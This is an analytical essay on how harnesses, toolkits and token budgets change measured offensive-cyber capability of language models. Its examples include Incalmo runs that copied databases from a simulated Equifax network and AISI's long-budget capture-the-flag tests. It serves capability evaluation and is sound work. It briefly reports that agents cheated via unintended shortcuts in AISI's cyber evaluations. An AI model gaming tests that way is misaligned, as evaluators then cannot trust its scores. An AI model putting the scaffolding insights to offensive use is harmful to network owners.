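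### Why the memory corruption gain is smaller than reported

The two scores in the rise from 24% to 76% come from different models. GPT-4 Turbo scored 76%, up from its original 16%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's original score was 14%, so the 24% was not its score either.

GPT-4 Turbo's own score therefore rose more, by 60 points, but only part of that rise came from the harness. Glazunov and Brand had added AddressSanitizer, which makes memory errors easier to detect, to the test environment. With the original prompt, this alone raised the score from 16% to 32%, and allowing 20 attempts raised it to 42%. Naptime accounts for the remaining 34 points.

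Some of the generated programs turned out to have an unintended and much easier solution. With the shortcut removed, GPT-4 Turbo scored 32% with the original prompt and 55% in Naptime, both with 20 attempts, so the gain from the harness fell to 23 points. With only one attempt, GPT-4 Turbo gained 6 points, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 3 points lower in Naptime than with the original prompt and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 5 points lower. Most of Naptime's advantage on these tests therefore depended on combining the tools with repeated attempts.

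Even the corrected figures measure the effect of adding a harness, not of replacing an old one with a new one. The original test gave the models no tools and no room to reason. Glazunov and Brand did not report a version with written reasoning but no tools, so their results can't separate the effect of the debugger and other tools from the effect of written reasoning.

### Where the benchmarks stand now

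InterCode-CTF is now too easy to distinguish between the strongest agents. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* puts its tasks at between 10 seconds and 10 minutes of human work. By 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on security tasks that take experts about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In 2025, GPT-5 outperformed about 90% of human teams in two live capture-the-flag competitions.

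InterCode-CTF remains useful for weaker models. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) uses it to test small models that run on a user's own computer. Inspect Evals, a collection maintained by the UK government, includes a version with 78 of the original tasks, listed as *InterCode*.

*Cyber-Zero* reports that Naptime developed into a project called Big Sleep, whose agent found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand had still called their agent's vulnerability research "rather basic". They pointed out that every benchmark program contained a flaw and that the agent always knew how to supply its input, whereas much of a researcher's work is finding the right place to look.

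## Claude Sonnet 3.5 with a special toolkit and Sonnet 4.5 with standard tools

InterCode-CTF and CyberSecEval 2 give an agent one small target at a time, but a real intrusion usually passes through many machines before the attacker reaches anything valuable. In *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks* (2025), Singer, Jain and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic tested models on simulated multi-machine networks, with and without a toolkit called Incalmo. Anthropic later tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on most of the same networks without the toolkit. Together, the results give a rough idea of how long it took before models could do without the toolkit what an older model had done with it.

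### How Incalmo divides the work

In an ordinary harness, the model writes every command itself. With Incalmo, it chooses among five high-level actions: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, search a machine for information, and copy data out. Code that doesn't use a language model then turns the action into commands, runs them and reports the result. When an action depends on a known security flaw, the code uses a ready-made exploit. The first version of Incalmo had five such exploits.

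Two services help the model plan. One keeps a structured record of what the agent has discovered, so the model doesn't have to search a long history of terminal output for important details. The other uses that record to suggest possible routes through the network. The model writes short Python functions that call the actions and services, and can repeat an action across dozens of machines at once.

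### Ten networks, with and without the toolkit

The ten networks had 25 to 50 machines each and no active defences. One reproduced the Equifax network from public reports on the company's 2017 data breach, with its 48 databases as the targets. Another was based on the attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel pipeline operator, and the rest used layouts from companies or earlier research. An agent partly succeeded if it obtained at least one target, such as a file, and fully succeeded if it obtained them all.

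Singer and colleagues first ran three models without Incalmo, five times on each network. The only success was in one run on one network, where Sonnet 3.5 obtained one file out of 25. They then tested six models with Incalmo. According to Anthropic, the models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four others, and all six achieved at least partial success on the Equifax network. These totals combine the results of several models, so they don't show any single model's success rate.

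A revised version of the study includes a cleaner comparison on 40 networks. Sonnet 4 obtained at least one target on 37 of them with Incalmo and on 3 with ExpertPromptShell, where the model writes its own commands. Because the model was the same, the difference comes from the harness.

The researchers also examined why agents failed without the toolkit. On the two networks where ExpertPromptShell did best, 47% to 90% of its commands were irrelevant to the task, and it carried out 6% to 41% of the relevant steps incorrectly, depending on the model and network. Long terminal output probably made planning harder. In one run, Sonnet 4 accumulated 54,000 tokens of history, and a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

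### Sonnet 4.5 on the Equifax network

For the release of Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested its models without Incalmo. The models used a plain command line on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with standard security tools (*System Card*, 2025). In a follow-up published by January 2026, Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 3.5 stage by stage on the Equifax network.

| Stage | Sonnet 3.5, standard tools | Sonnet 3.5, Incalmo | Sonnet 4.5, standard tools |
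|---|---|---|---|
| **Find the target machines** | Gave up | Toolkit did it in seconds | Model did it in about two minutes |
| **Identify a flaw** | Not reached | Toolkit supplied it | Model recognised it unaided |
| **Gain access** | Not reached | Toolkit did it when the model asked | Model wrote the code |
| **Copy data out** | Not reached | 48 databases | At least two databases |

With standard tools, Sonnet 3.5 searched its own computer, decided that the environment was too restricted, and stopped without scanning the target network. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of five runs.

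Anthropic's accounts differ on how much data Sonnet 4.5 obtained. The stage-by-stage comparison lists "2+ database files", but the security specialist Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, quotes Anthropic's main post as saying the model can extract all the simulated personal information. The two statements may describe different runs. If Sonnet 4.5 obtained at most two databases, it had not yet matched the older model with Incalmo.

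The comparison leaves out Sonnet 4.5 with Incalmo, so the interaction between model and harness remains unknown.

### About 11 to 15 months on one network

Anthropic released two models under the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first in June 2024 and an upgraded one in October 2024. Singer and colleagues refer only to "Sonnet 3.5". From June 2024 to the release of Sonnet 4.5 is 15 months, and from October it is 11. The October model seems more likely, because the study also tested Claude Haiku 3.5, which was not available to developers until November 2024. But the researchers could have tested Sonnet earlier or kept using the June version, so the start date remains uncertain. (Counting from the study's publication in January 2025 instead would give eight months.)

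On the Equifax network, Sonnet 3.5 with the toolkit achieved a result that a Claude model released 11 to 15 months later roughly matched without it. If obtaining one file counts as a match, the gap shrinks to between 7 and 11 months, because Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, obtained one file from this network with ExpertPromptShell in the revised study.

The gap also varies widely between networks. The table uses the easiest standard, which is obtaining at least one target without Incalmo. "Four-layer chain" and "Dumbbell A" are two of the layouts from earlier research.

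| Network | Claude model that met the standard | Months after Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Four-layer chain** | Sonnet 3.5 | 0 |
| **Equifax** | Sonnet 4 | 7 to 11 |
| **Dumbbell A** | Sonnet 4.5 | 11 to 15 |
| **Five networks in Anthropic's tests** | None by September 2025 | More than 11 to 15 |

These results come from slightly different command-line harnesses, and a model earlier than Sonnet 4 may have been able to obtain a file from the Equifax network. The range is still too wide to treat the Equifax figure as a general rate.

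The last row matters most for any average. Anthropic tested nine networks, and on five of them no Claude model obtained a single target without Incalmo. With Incalmo, older models had at least partly succeeded on nine of the original ten networks, so they must have had some success on at least four of these five. On those networks, the toolkit's lead was still growing in September 2025 and its final length is unknown, so an average that left them out would be too low.

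Some of the progress also came from training aimed at security. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) explains that a small research team worked on Sonnet 4.5's ability to find and patch flaws and to test simulated infrastructure for weaknesses. The team avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, but testing infrastructure for weaknesses is close to what the simulated networks test. General model progress alone might therefore have taken longer than the 11 to 15 months.

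### How little two successes in five can show

Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of five runs, a rate of 40%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 85%. Five runs are too few to tell whether it compromises this network rarely or usually.

This uncertainty affects both the success rate and the count of months. If Sonnet 4.5's true success rate were 20%, it would fail all five runs about a third of the time, and the gap would then appear longer than 15 months. The opposite mistake is possible with earlier models, since five failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 45%. Anthropic makes a related point about its other security tests, where repeated runs revealed impressive performance from models several generations old.

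The run counts alone don't establish that Sonnet 4.5 was better on this network. Without Incalmo, Sonnet 3.5 had no successes in five runs in the original study, and Sonnet 4.5 had two in five. If the models were equally capable, both successes would belong to Sonnet 4.5 by chance 22% of the time. The stages each model reached are stronger evidence of a real difference, because Sonnet 3.5 stopped before finding the targets and Sonnet 4.5 completed the whole chain. Cybench results also suggest a real difference. With ten attempts per task, Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the tasks, against 35.9% for Sonnet 3.7, released seven months earlier.

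### Eliciting an ability or supplying it

The main objection to treating Incalmo's gain as better elicitation is that the toolkit does much of the work being tested. A harness elicits an ability when it removes an obstacle, for example by showing the model its full command history, and the model then does the task itself. When the harness's own code does the part that the model couldn't do, the harness supplies the ability, and the gain isn't evidence that the model already had it.

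On the Equifax network, Incalmo's code found the machines, identified the flaw and exploited it. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the tools were built with these scenarios in mind and that threatening real networks would require new tools. CIO Dive quotes Singer as saying it is "unclear how well Incalmo generalizes to other networks".

Anthropic concludes from the Sonnet 3.5 runs that "the strategic reasoning was present when lower-level actions were handled", while technical knowledge and independent problem-solving were missing. The model did have to decide what to scan, which machine to enter and what to do next. But the Equifax network is weak evidence of strategic skill in Sonnet 3.5 in particular, because all six models tested with Incalmo had at least partial success there. Even Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, extracted all the databases in the revised study.

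The revised study has better evidence, from experiments that removed or replaced parts of the toolkit:

- **Ready-made small steps.** Singer and colleagues replaced the five high-level actions with 19 smaller ones, which included ready-made exploits. None of ten models obtained a target on any of ten networks.
- **No planning services.** When the models could no longer consult the record of the network or the suggested routes, they succeeded on one to five fewer networks but still obtained some targets.
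- **Sonnet 3.5 in place of the code.** When copies of Sonnet 3.5 carried out all five actions, the agent failed on all three networks tested. When Sonnet 3.5 took over only the movement between machines and code did the rest, the agent obtained targets on all three, including Equifax.

The models failed when given 19 small actions, even though they had much of the attack knowledge in ready-made form. This is evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that built-in attack knowledge explains the whole gain. The models also needed code that combined the small steps into larger ones. But this limits Anthropic's reading too, since the models could plan only when the steps were large.

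The movement experiment suggests that Sonnet 3.5 had more technical ability than its run with standard tools showed. That run ended at the first stage, so it never tested whether the model could write a working exploit, though Anthropic writes that the model "lacked this capability entirely". Sonnet 3.5 could gain access to other machines when the toolkit handled the surrounding work, although it may have used existing tools and not an exploit of its own. A simpler harness that only told the model to keep going, or reminded it where the targets were, might have brought out some of this ability, which would have been elicitation in the strict sense.

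The models did plan, but only at a basic level. They sometimes stopped after obtaining one target, and in many runs they never queried the toolkit for remaining routes. On the three networks where Sonnet 4 failed with Incalmo, it didn't seem to take into account that a scan from inside the network could reveal machines that an outside scan had missed. In one run, Haiku 3.5 infected the same 15 servers twice, which took an extra 35 minutes.

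One way to measure how much Sonnet 3.5 contributes would be to have a simple script choose Incalmo's actions instead. If the script did nearly as well, that would suggest the model's planning contributed little. Singer and colleagues tested Caldera, an automated attack tool with no language model, and found that it often attacked its own host machine. But Caldera lacks Incalmo's high-level actions, so its poor result doesn't show how much the model's planning matters.

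On the present evidence, Incalmo did most of the technical work for Sonnet 3.5 and also brought out a modest ability to plan and some technical skill that the plain test had missed. The 11 to 15 months are therefore mainly the time Claude models took to learn to do the work that Incalmo's code had done for Sonnet 3.5, which makes them a poor measure of how much the plain test had underestimated Sonnet 3.5 itself.

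For someone defending a network, whether an attacker can get both the model and the toolkit matters more than which of them supplies the ability. An Incalmo run cost at most about $15, and the researchers planned to publish the code, but an attacker would still have had to add exploits and tools that suited the target. Sonnet 4.5 needed no such preparation on the Equifax network. Anthropic likewise concludes in its system card that as models improve, specialised harnesses become less necessary, and the ability can spread faster and to more kinds of target.

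## The UK AI Security Institute's tests of better harnesses and larger budgets

Incalmo's code did much of the technical work, so the Carnegie Mellon results are a poor guide to how much a more ordinary harness improvement helps. AISI has measured two ordinary improvements on its private security tasks. In 2025 it spent two weeks improving the harness around one model, and in 2026 it gave older and newer models the same, much larger token budget.

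### Two weeks of work on one model's harness

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes the first experiment. AISI started with a leading model, which it does not name, and its best harness for security tasks at the time. Over two weeks, it improved the command-line tool, gave the model more interactive tools and revised the system prompts, the instructions a model receives at the start of a run. Some of the new instructions drew on CAPEC, a public catalogue of common attack patterns. AISI also changed the agent's architecture to suit longer tasks.

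It then ran the same model in both harnesses with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, using 15 repeats for the new harness and 10 for the old. The new harness raised the average success rate by 9.8 percentage points.

AISI started from its own best harness, so this gain comes from replacing a good harness with a better one. It is close to the 8 points that METR measured for GPT-4 and far below the 42 points that GPT-4o gained on InterCode-CTF, where the original harness seems to have suited the model badly.

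AISI takes the result as a sign that evaluations without a custom harness may underestimate what models can do. Avoiding such underestimates is also a main purpose of AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. AISI adds that better reasoning and better harnesses probably interact to improve performance, but the experiment can't test this because it used only one model.

### The token saving

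The new harness also needed fewer tokens. It reached a 25% success rate with around 13% of the tokens that the old one needed. The token-efficiency multiplier is the ratio of the two amounts:

tokens with the old harness / tokens with the new harness = 1 / 0.13 ≈ 7.7.

If the old harness needed 2 million tokens per attempt to reach 25%, for example, the new one would need about 260,000.

The multiplier is less precise than it looks, mainly because of possible errors in the success rates. Success rises slowly with the budget, so a small error in a success rate corresponds to a large change in tokens. Rounding has little effect, since any value from 12.5% to 13.5% gives a multiplier between 7.4 and 8.0.

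A rough calculation shows how much the multiplier depends on the size of the gap. If both harnesses gain the same number of points each time the budget doubles, a multiplier of 7.7, or about 2.9 doublings, and a gap of 9.8 points imply about 3.3 points per doubling. If the true gap were 2 points smaller or larger, the multiplier would be about 5 or about 12.

The figure also applies only to a 25% success rate. A saving can't be calculated for success rates that the old harness never reached within 2.5 million tokens, because there is no old token count to compare with. The saving is in the tokens an agent uses while it works, not in the compute used to train a model.

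Even so, a reduction in token use this large affects any test with a fixed token cap, because switching to the more efficient harness has the same effect as raising the cap. If the multiplier held at larger budgets, the new harness with 2.5 million tokens would match the old one with about 19 million.

### Development tasks and test tasks

AISI doesn't make clear whether it measured the gain on the same tasks it used to improve the harness. In the main text, it reports the 9.8-point gain on its "development set", which usually means the tasks a team uses to try out changes. But in the chart caption, it says the two weeks of experiments took place on "a separate development task set".

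If the caption is right, the test tasks were new to the harness, and the gain should carry over to similar tasks. If AISI tuned the harness on the tasks in the chart, the measured gain is probably too high, because a team that tries many prompts and keeps the best ones will keep some that happen to suit those tasks. The token saving would have the same bias, because it comes from the same runs.

Wei and colleagues avoided this problem in their InterCode-CTF experiments by setting aside 36 tasks for the final test. Until AISI clarifies what it did, the 9.8-point gain is good evidence that two weeks of work can noticeably improve a harness, but weaker evidence of how much that harness would help on new tasks.

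### Basic and best harnesses on SWE-bench

The same publication compares harnesses over a longer period on SWE-bench, a public benchmark of software engineering tasks. Its chart shows the strongest model at each date in a simple ReAct loop, alongside the strongest agent, which combines the strongest model with the best harness that outside developers had built by then.

The gap was widest in late 2024, when the best harness added "almost 40%" to the average success rate. AISI doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. From a base of 40%, for example, a gain of 40 points would give 80%, while a relative gain of 40% would give 56%. Elsewhere, AISI writes the 9.8-point gain as "9.8%", so it may mean points here too.

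AISI also observes that, historically, even the newest model in the basic harness did not match the previous generation's best agent. On this benchmark, a good harness therefore improved results more than a new generation of models did. But the comparison favours the outside agents, because the upper line takes the best result from the many teams competing on SWE-bench, while the lower line uses a single simple design. The best of many entries will score higher partly because of luck and tuning on public tasks.

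The two lines had begun to converge in the most recent results. One possible reason is that newer models need less help from a harness, which would fit METR's finding that Claude Code and Codex had no clear advantage over simpler harnesses. AISI mentions two others, that the benchmark may be close to its ceiling and that outside developers may not yet have adapted their harnesses to the newest models.

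Because scores can't exceed 100%, the gap can shrink even when the harness remains just as useful. A harness that always prevents half of a model's failures would raise one model from 40% to 70%, a gain of 30 points, but a stronger model only from 80% to 90%. Comparing failure rates or using a harder benchmark would help to rule this out. AISI concludes that harnesses may well remain a key factor, and the chart doesn't settle the question for software, let alone for security.

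### Older and newer models with 50 million tokens

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published a study of how agents perform when allowed to work for much longer. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private security tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used context compaction or something similar.

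The larger token budget mostly lets an agent take more turns. An agent normally rereads its recent history on every turn, which uses up tokens quickly. If it reads and writes 100,000 tokens per turn, a budget of 2.5 million tokens would last 25 turns, and 50 million would last 500.

Before these tests, evaluators had little reason to allow that many steps. Earlier models often lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes or planned badly, so they wasted most of the extra tokens. In the new tests, both groups of models improved with the larger budget, and the newer ones improved more. AISI estimates that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allow.

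Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In a suite of 71 tasks, that would be about six. If testing had stopped at 10 million tokens, those tasks would have seemed too hard for every model in the study.

Success rates rose by roughly the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens therefore adds about as many points as going from 2.5 to 5 million, but takes ten times as many additional tokens.

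Individual runs were still cheap. At the 50-million limit, a run cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs ranged from under $1 on average for easier challenges to nearly $100 for some of the hardest. Testing many models on many tasks, with several repeats of each, makes the method expensive.

To decide when a larger budget is worth paying for, Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $10 per run and a 30% success rate, it would be about $33. The cost per success is high when the budget is too small for the agent to finish anything, falls as the agent starts to succeed, and rises again once the extra money mostly prolongs runs that will fail anyway. Irregular argues in *When Success Rates Mislead* that many attackers could afford even a $1,000 operation. By that standard, it is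 reasonable to assume a budget of 50 million tokens.

### Ten models on the same 71 tasks

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) analysed a larger set of AISI's results. Their main experiment covered software, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. For security, they reused earlier data from 71 capture-the-flag tasks and from The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network.

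| Model | Released | 71 capture-the-flag tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o3** | April 2025 | Yes | No |
| **GPT-5** | August 2025 | Yes | No |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | September 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | November 2025 | Yes | No |
| **GPT-5.1 Codex** | November 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| **GPT-5.2 Codex** | December 2025 | Yes | No |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | February 2026 | Yes | Yes |
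| **GPT-5.3 Codex** | February 2026 | Yes | No |
| **GPT-5.4** | March 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| **Claude Mythos Preview** | April 2026 | Yes | Yes |

Each model attempted each capture-the-flag task five times, with context compaction and a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. The agent learned whether it had solved the task but received no hints about partial progress.

As in METR's GPT-4 tests, a long run also shows what the agent would have scored with a smaller budget. A run that found the flag after 12 million tokens counts as a failure at any smaller budget and a success at any larger one. Averaging over all runs gives a curve of success rate against budget. This method assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a lower limit, but an agent that knew about the limit might have hurried or changed its plan.

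Newer models ended higher on this curve, and their scores rose faster with each tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured both patterns with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Release date had a correlation of 0.944 with both the final score and the rate of increase. With ten models, this means that about one of the 45 pairs was in the wrong order on each measure.

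The two correlations are not independent evidence, though. The rate of increase is the average gain from when a model first passes 5% to when its curve flattens or the budget runs out, so a model with a higher final score will usually have a higher rate too.

None of the ten models had levelled off at 50 million tokens by the researchers' definition, but that definition counts even slow improvement as rising. A curve only needs a latest rate of increase of at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. With 355 runs per model, two additional successes between 25 and 50 million tokens would meet that threshold.

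### More tasks solved, and more reliably

McFadyen and colleagues also examined how the newer models improved. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of its five runs. For those tasks, they looked at how often the model succeeded and how many tokens it wrote before finding the solution. They estimated the change from the oldest model to the newest for tasks of average difficulty.

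The estimated chance that a task was within reach rose by 49 percentage points, with the largest gains on harder tasks. The success rate on tasks within reach rose by 22 points. The newest model wrote about a quarter as many tokens per solution as the oldest. Some of these comparisons use different tasks for different models, because newer models have more tasks within reach. On the 27 tasks within reach of all ten models, the newest wrote about 40% as many tokens as the oldest.

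Over one year, better models cut the tokens written per solution by a factor of 2.5 to 4, while AISI's two weeks of harness work cut token use by a factor of 7.7. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts only the tokens a model writes and the second also counts those it reads. They still suggest that changing the harness can affect token use at least as much as a year of new models, so comparing models at a fixed token cap is risky if their harnesses differ.

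AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in the summer of 2026, reports that newer models do better on average but do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

### Why larger budgets make progress look faster

The most important result for comparisons over time is that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with a limit of 2.5 million. AISI fitted both trends to the best models released over the past year.

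The 80% horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours for one recent model, and from roughly 2 hours to roughly 14 hours at the frontier.

The trend is steeper because newer models improved by a larger factor than older ones. As with METR's re-estimates, an equal percentage gain for every model would have left the doubling time unchanged.

The table below illustrates this. The second row uses AISI's rounded figures for the frontier. The first row is invented, on the assumption that the horizon with the smaller budget doubled every four months for a year.

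| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens | Gain from the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Older model (invented)** | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 times |
| **Frontier in 2026 (AISI)** | 2 hours | 14 hours | 7 times |
| **Growth over the year** | 8 times | 28 times | |

An eightfold increase is three doublings, and a 28-fold increase is about 4.8. The trend is therefore 60% steeper with the larger budget, and the doubling time falls from 4 months to 2.5. Both columns cover the same models, so the trends differ only because the newer model gained 3.5 times as much from the extra tokens as the older one. This ratio is the interaction from the crossed comparison.

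The table also shows that comparing an old score with a new one can mislead if their token budgets differ. An evaluator who tested the older model with 2.5 million tokens and the newer one with 50 million would find a 56-fold increase, from 15 minutes to 14 hours. Only a factor of 8 or 28 comes from the model, depending on which budget is held fixed. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing generations at equal budgets over a wide range. The choice of budget also matters to anyone who uses the doubling time to convert a harness gain into months of progress.

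AISI's data suggest why newer models benefit more from larger budgets. Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens, roughly in proportion, even in the successful runs that used the fewest tokens. A low token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. This makes little difference to a model that couldn't have solved them anyway, but it stops a stronger model from finishing many tasks it could otherwise solve.

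In AISI's examples, 20 times the token budget raised the models' horizons by a factor of only six or seven. If tokens were the only limit, the horizons should have risen by a factor of at least 20, so the models' own abilities probably still limited them.

The Last Ones shows the same pattern on a single long task, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With limits of up to 100 million, Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving early, apparently because it could not do the remaining steps. GPT-5.1 Codex, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were still making progress when the budget ran out. Mythos Preview also stopped improving, but only after completing most of the steps.

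Lyptus Research, which also measures time horizons for security tasks, found that GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the budget increased from 2 million to 10 million tokens, according to The Decoder. This supports AISI's finding that budgets matter, but a result for one model can't show whether newer models gain more from larger budgets.

### How reliable is the 60% figure?

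The direction of the result is more certain than its size. The frontier estimate of 14 hours is longer than the longest task in AISI's suite, which takes 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI reported in May 2026 that Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with 2.5 million tokens. With so few failures on long tasks, it is hard to estimate the task length at which the success rate would fall to 80%.

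The estimate therefore depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. AISI used a fit with a statistical penalty, and METR found that the penalty in its own fit raised the horizons of strong models. AISI's penalty may work differently, but a similar effect would make the trend at 50 million tokens look steeper than it is. The increase from 40 minutes to 4 hours is more reliable, because both figures fall within the range of task lengths.

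Cheating could also have affected the scores. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A longer run gives an agent more time to find an unintended shortcut, so some late successes may not reflect the skill the task was meant to test.

The effect of larger budgets also differs between fields. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, raising the limit above the usual range added 1.3 points on one software benchmark and 0.3 on another. Security tasks may benefit more because agents can check their work by testing whether an attack succeeds. The 60% figure is therefore a poor guide to how budgets affect trends outside security.

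### One long run or many short ones

A budget of 50 million tokens allows one long attempt or 20 attempts of 2.5 million tokens each. AISI's horizon estimates use one long attempt. The choice matters for older models, which may do better starting over than continuing a long attempt that has gone wrong.

AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate might rise from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million. This doesn't show whether one long attempt is better than repeated short ones, because 50 million tokens would also cover 25 attempts of 2 million each. Together, those attempts would solve 72% of tasks if each had an independent 5% chance of solving any given task, but only 5% if the model solved the same tasks every time. We can't tell from the average success rate which case is closer to the truth.

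McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones on their five benchmarks outside security. At the full budget, the ten shorter attempts did better on average on all five, though only slightly on three. The advantage also tended to be smaller for newer models. If security tasks follow the same pattern, a single long run underestimates older models more than newer ones. Letting each model use its tokens in whichever way works best for it would then raise the older models' scores more, and the trend at 50 million tokens would be less steep.

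*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares coding agents with expert human contestants on programming contest tasks, using Elo ratings, which rank players by their results against each other. After the first few context compactions, the agents improved no faster than if they had repeatedly started again and kept the best answer. The human experts improved faster than that. AISI measured success rates on different tasks, so its security results don't contradict this finding, but they also don't show that continuing a long run works better than starting a new attempt.

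### Dividing the gain between harness and model

AISI states that it "cannot precisely quantify the relative contributions of scaffold design and model capability". The budget study changed both the token limit and how the harness handles long histories. Without compaction of those histories, most of the additional budget would have been unusable, so part of the gain is due to the harness. But the same type of harness helped newer models more than older ones, which AISI takes as evidence that the ability to use a large budget depends on the model.

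That inference is reasonable, although it applies to only one type of harness. McFadyen and colleagues list their use of a single ReAct-style harness as a limitation and warn that a different harness could change the results.

Compaction makes the division difficult. In McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment, the harness prompted the model to summarise its history once that history exceeded 130,000 tokens. If the security runs worked the same way, an older model could have failed because its summary left out an important detail, and a different harness might have prevented this.

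An evaluator could test this by having a newer model write the summaries for an older one. If the older model then gained almost as much from 50 million tokens as the newer model does, poor summaries would explain much of the difference between them. If it still gained little, the more likely limit would be its ability to solve the tasks.

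## Penetration-testing agents compared with plain agents on the same model

McFadyen and colleagues ran all their models in one simple harness. Companies and universities have built much more elaborate ones for penetration testing, which means authorised simulated attacks meant to find a system's weaknesses. They often introduce a new harness together with a newer model. Three studies from 2026 instead compare harnesses on the same model, and one of them also tests newer models in an unchanged harness.

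### Three plain coding agents on GPT-5

Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, measured how well general coding agents do without security-specific design. They ran three open-source agents, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, on the XBOW benchmark, which has 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications, each with a hidden flag. All three agents used GPT-5, could spend up to $0.75 per task and went through the benchmark twice. The researchers planted a new random flag before every run so that a model could not succeed by remembering an old one.

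They then kept Codex and replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, with higher spending limits of $1.50 and $5.

| Harness and model | Solved in pass 1 | Solved in pass 2 | Solved in at least one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pi, GPT-5** | 58 | 46 | 65 |
| **OpenCode, GPT-5** | 57 | 54 | 67 |
| **Codex, GPT-5** | 70 | 70 | 81 |
| **Codex, GPT-5.2** | 84 | 82 | 92 |
| **Codex, GPT-5.5** | 96 | 96 | 99 |

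On GPT-5, Codex outperformed the other two agents in the first pass by a statistically significant margin. Codex also cost about 2.3 times as much to run, partly because the others gave up earlier on many tasks. OpenAI makes both Codex and the GPT models, so the lead might shrink with another company's model.

Adding security instructions to Codex did not help. It solved 64 and 58 tasks in the two passes with a detailed security prompt, and 60 and 68 with a different one. Both versions cost more than the default.

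### What two specialised harnesses added

Dhakal and colleagues compared Codex with the published scores of two penetration-testing agents. MAPTA divides the work among a coordinator, agents that carry out the attack and a validator that checks whether it worked. PentestGPT V2 has 38 tools, a memory, an estimate of each task's difficulty and a search over possible attack paths. The researchers subtracted Codex's average score on the closest available model from each published score:

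- **MAPTA, on GPT-5:** 76.9% − 67.3% = 9.6 points.
- **PentestGPT V2, on GPT-5.2:** 85.0% − 79.8% = 5.2 points.

Both figures are rough because the researchers did not rerun either agent. The budgets differed, and about 40 of the 104 applications needed repairs before they would run, so the tasks were not exactly the same.

Chance could also explain some of the difference. On GPT-5, Codex solved 22 tasks in only one of its two runs. If the specialised agents vary as much from run to run, a single run of an equally good agent would typically differ from Codex's two-run average by about 4 tasks. MAPTA's lead of 10 tasks is unlikely to be chance alone, but PentestGPT V2's lead of about 5 could be.

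The choice of baseline matters even more, because the same harness can look much more valuable when compared with a weaker plain agent. Pi averaged 50% on GPT-5, so MAPTA's lead over Pi would have been 26.9 points. Dhakal and colleagues treat a lead above 15 points as substantial and one between 5 and 15 as a sign that the design may help.

A second attempt closed both gaps. Codex solved 77.9% of the tasks in at least one of two passes with GPT-5, slightly more than MAPTA's score, and 88.5% with GPT-5.2. But two passes with GPT-5 cost about $0.53 per task, compared with $0.21 for MAPTA. On these figures, MAPTA's design mainly saves money and raises the chance of success on the first try.

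### Why the baseline needs the same model

Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 added 25 points to Codex's average score, far more than either specialised harness appeared to add. The higher spending limit explains only part of the gain, because GPT-5.5 solved 89 tasks for at most $0.75 each, while GPT-5 solved 81 in both passes combined. Some of the gain could still come from familiarity with the public tasks, even though the flags were random.

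Codex scores 92% on GPT-5.5 without any security-specific design. A new penetration-testing harness that matched this score on the same model would therefore have added nothing, even though it would beat MAPTA's 77% on GPT-5 by 15 points. For this reason, Dhakal and colleagues ask developers to publish the score of a plain coding agent on the same model, along with budgets and the variation between runs, before crediting a gain to their design.

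### Adding specialised roles one at a time

Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) built their own harnesses for *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, which allows a cleaner comparison. They started with a single agent, the executor, which explores the application and attacks it. They then added an evaluator, which scores each proposed action and can send it back for improvement. The most complete design also has a planner, which explores the application first and writes a plan for the other two agents. They ran each design three times on each of 30 XBOW tasks, using GPT-5 and at most 50 steps per run.

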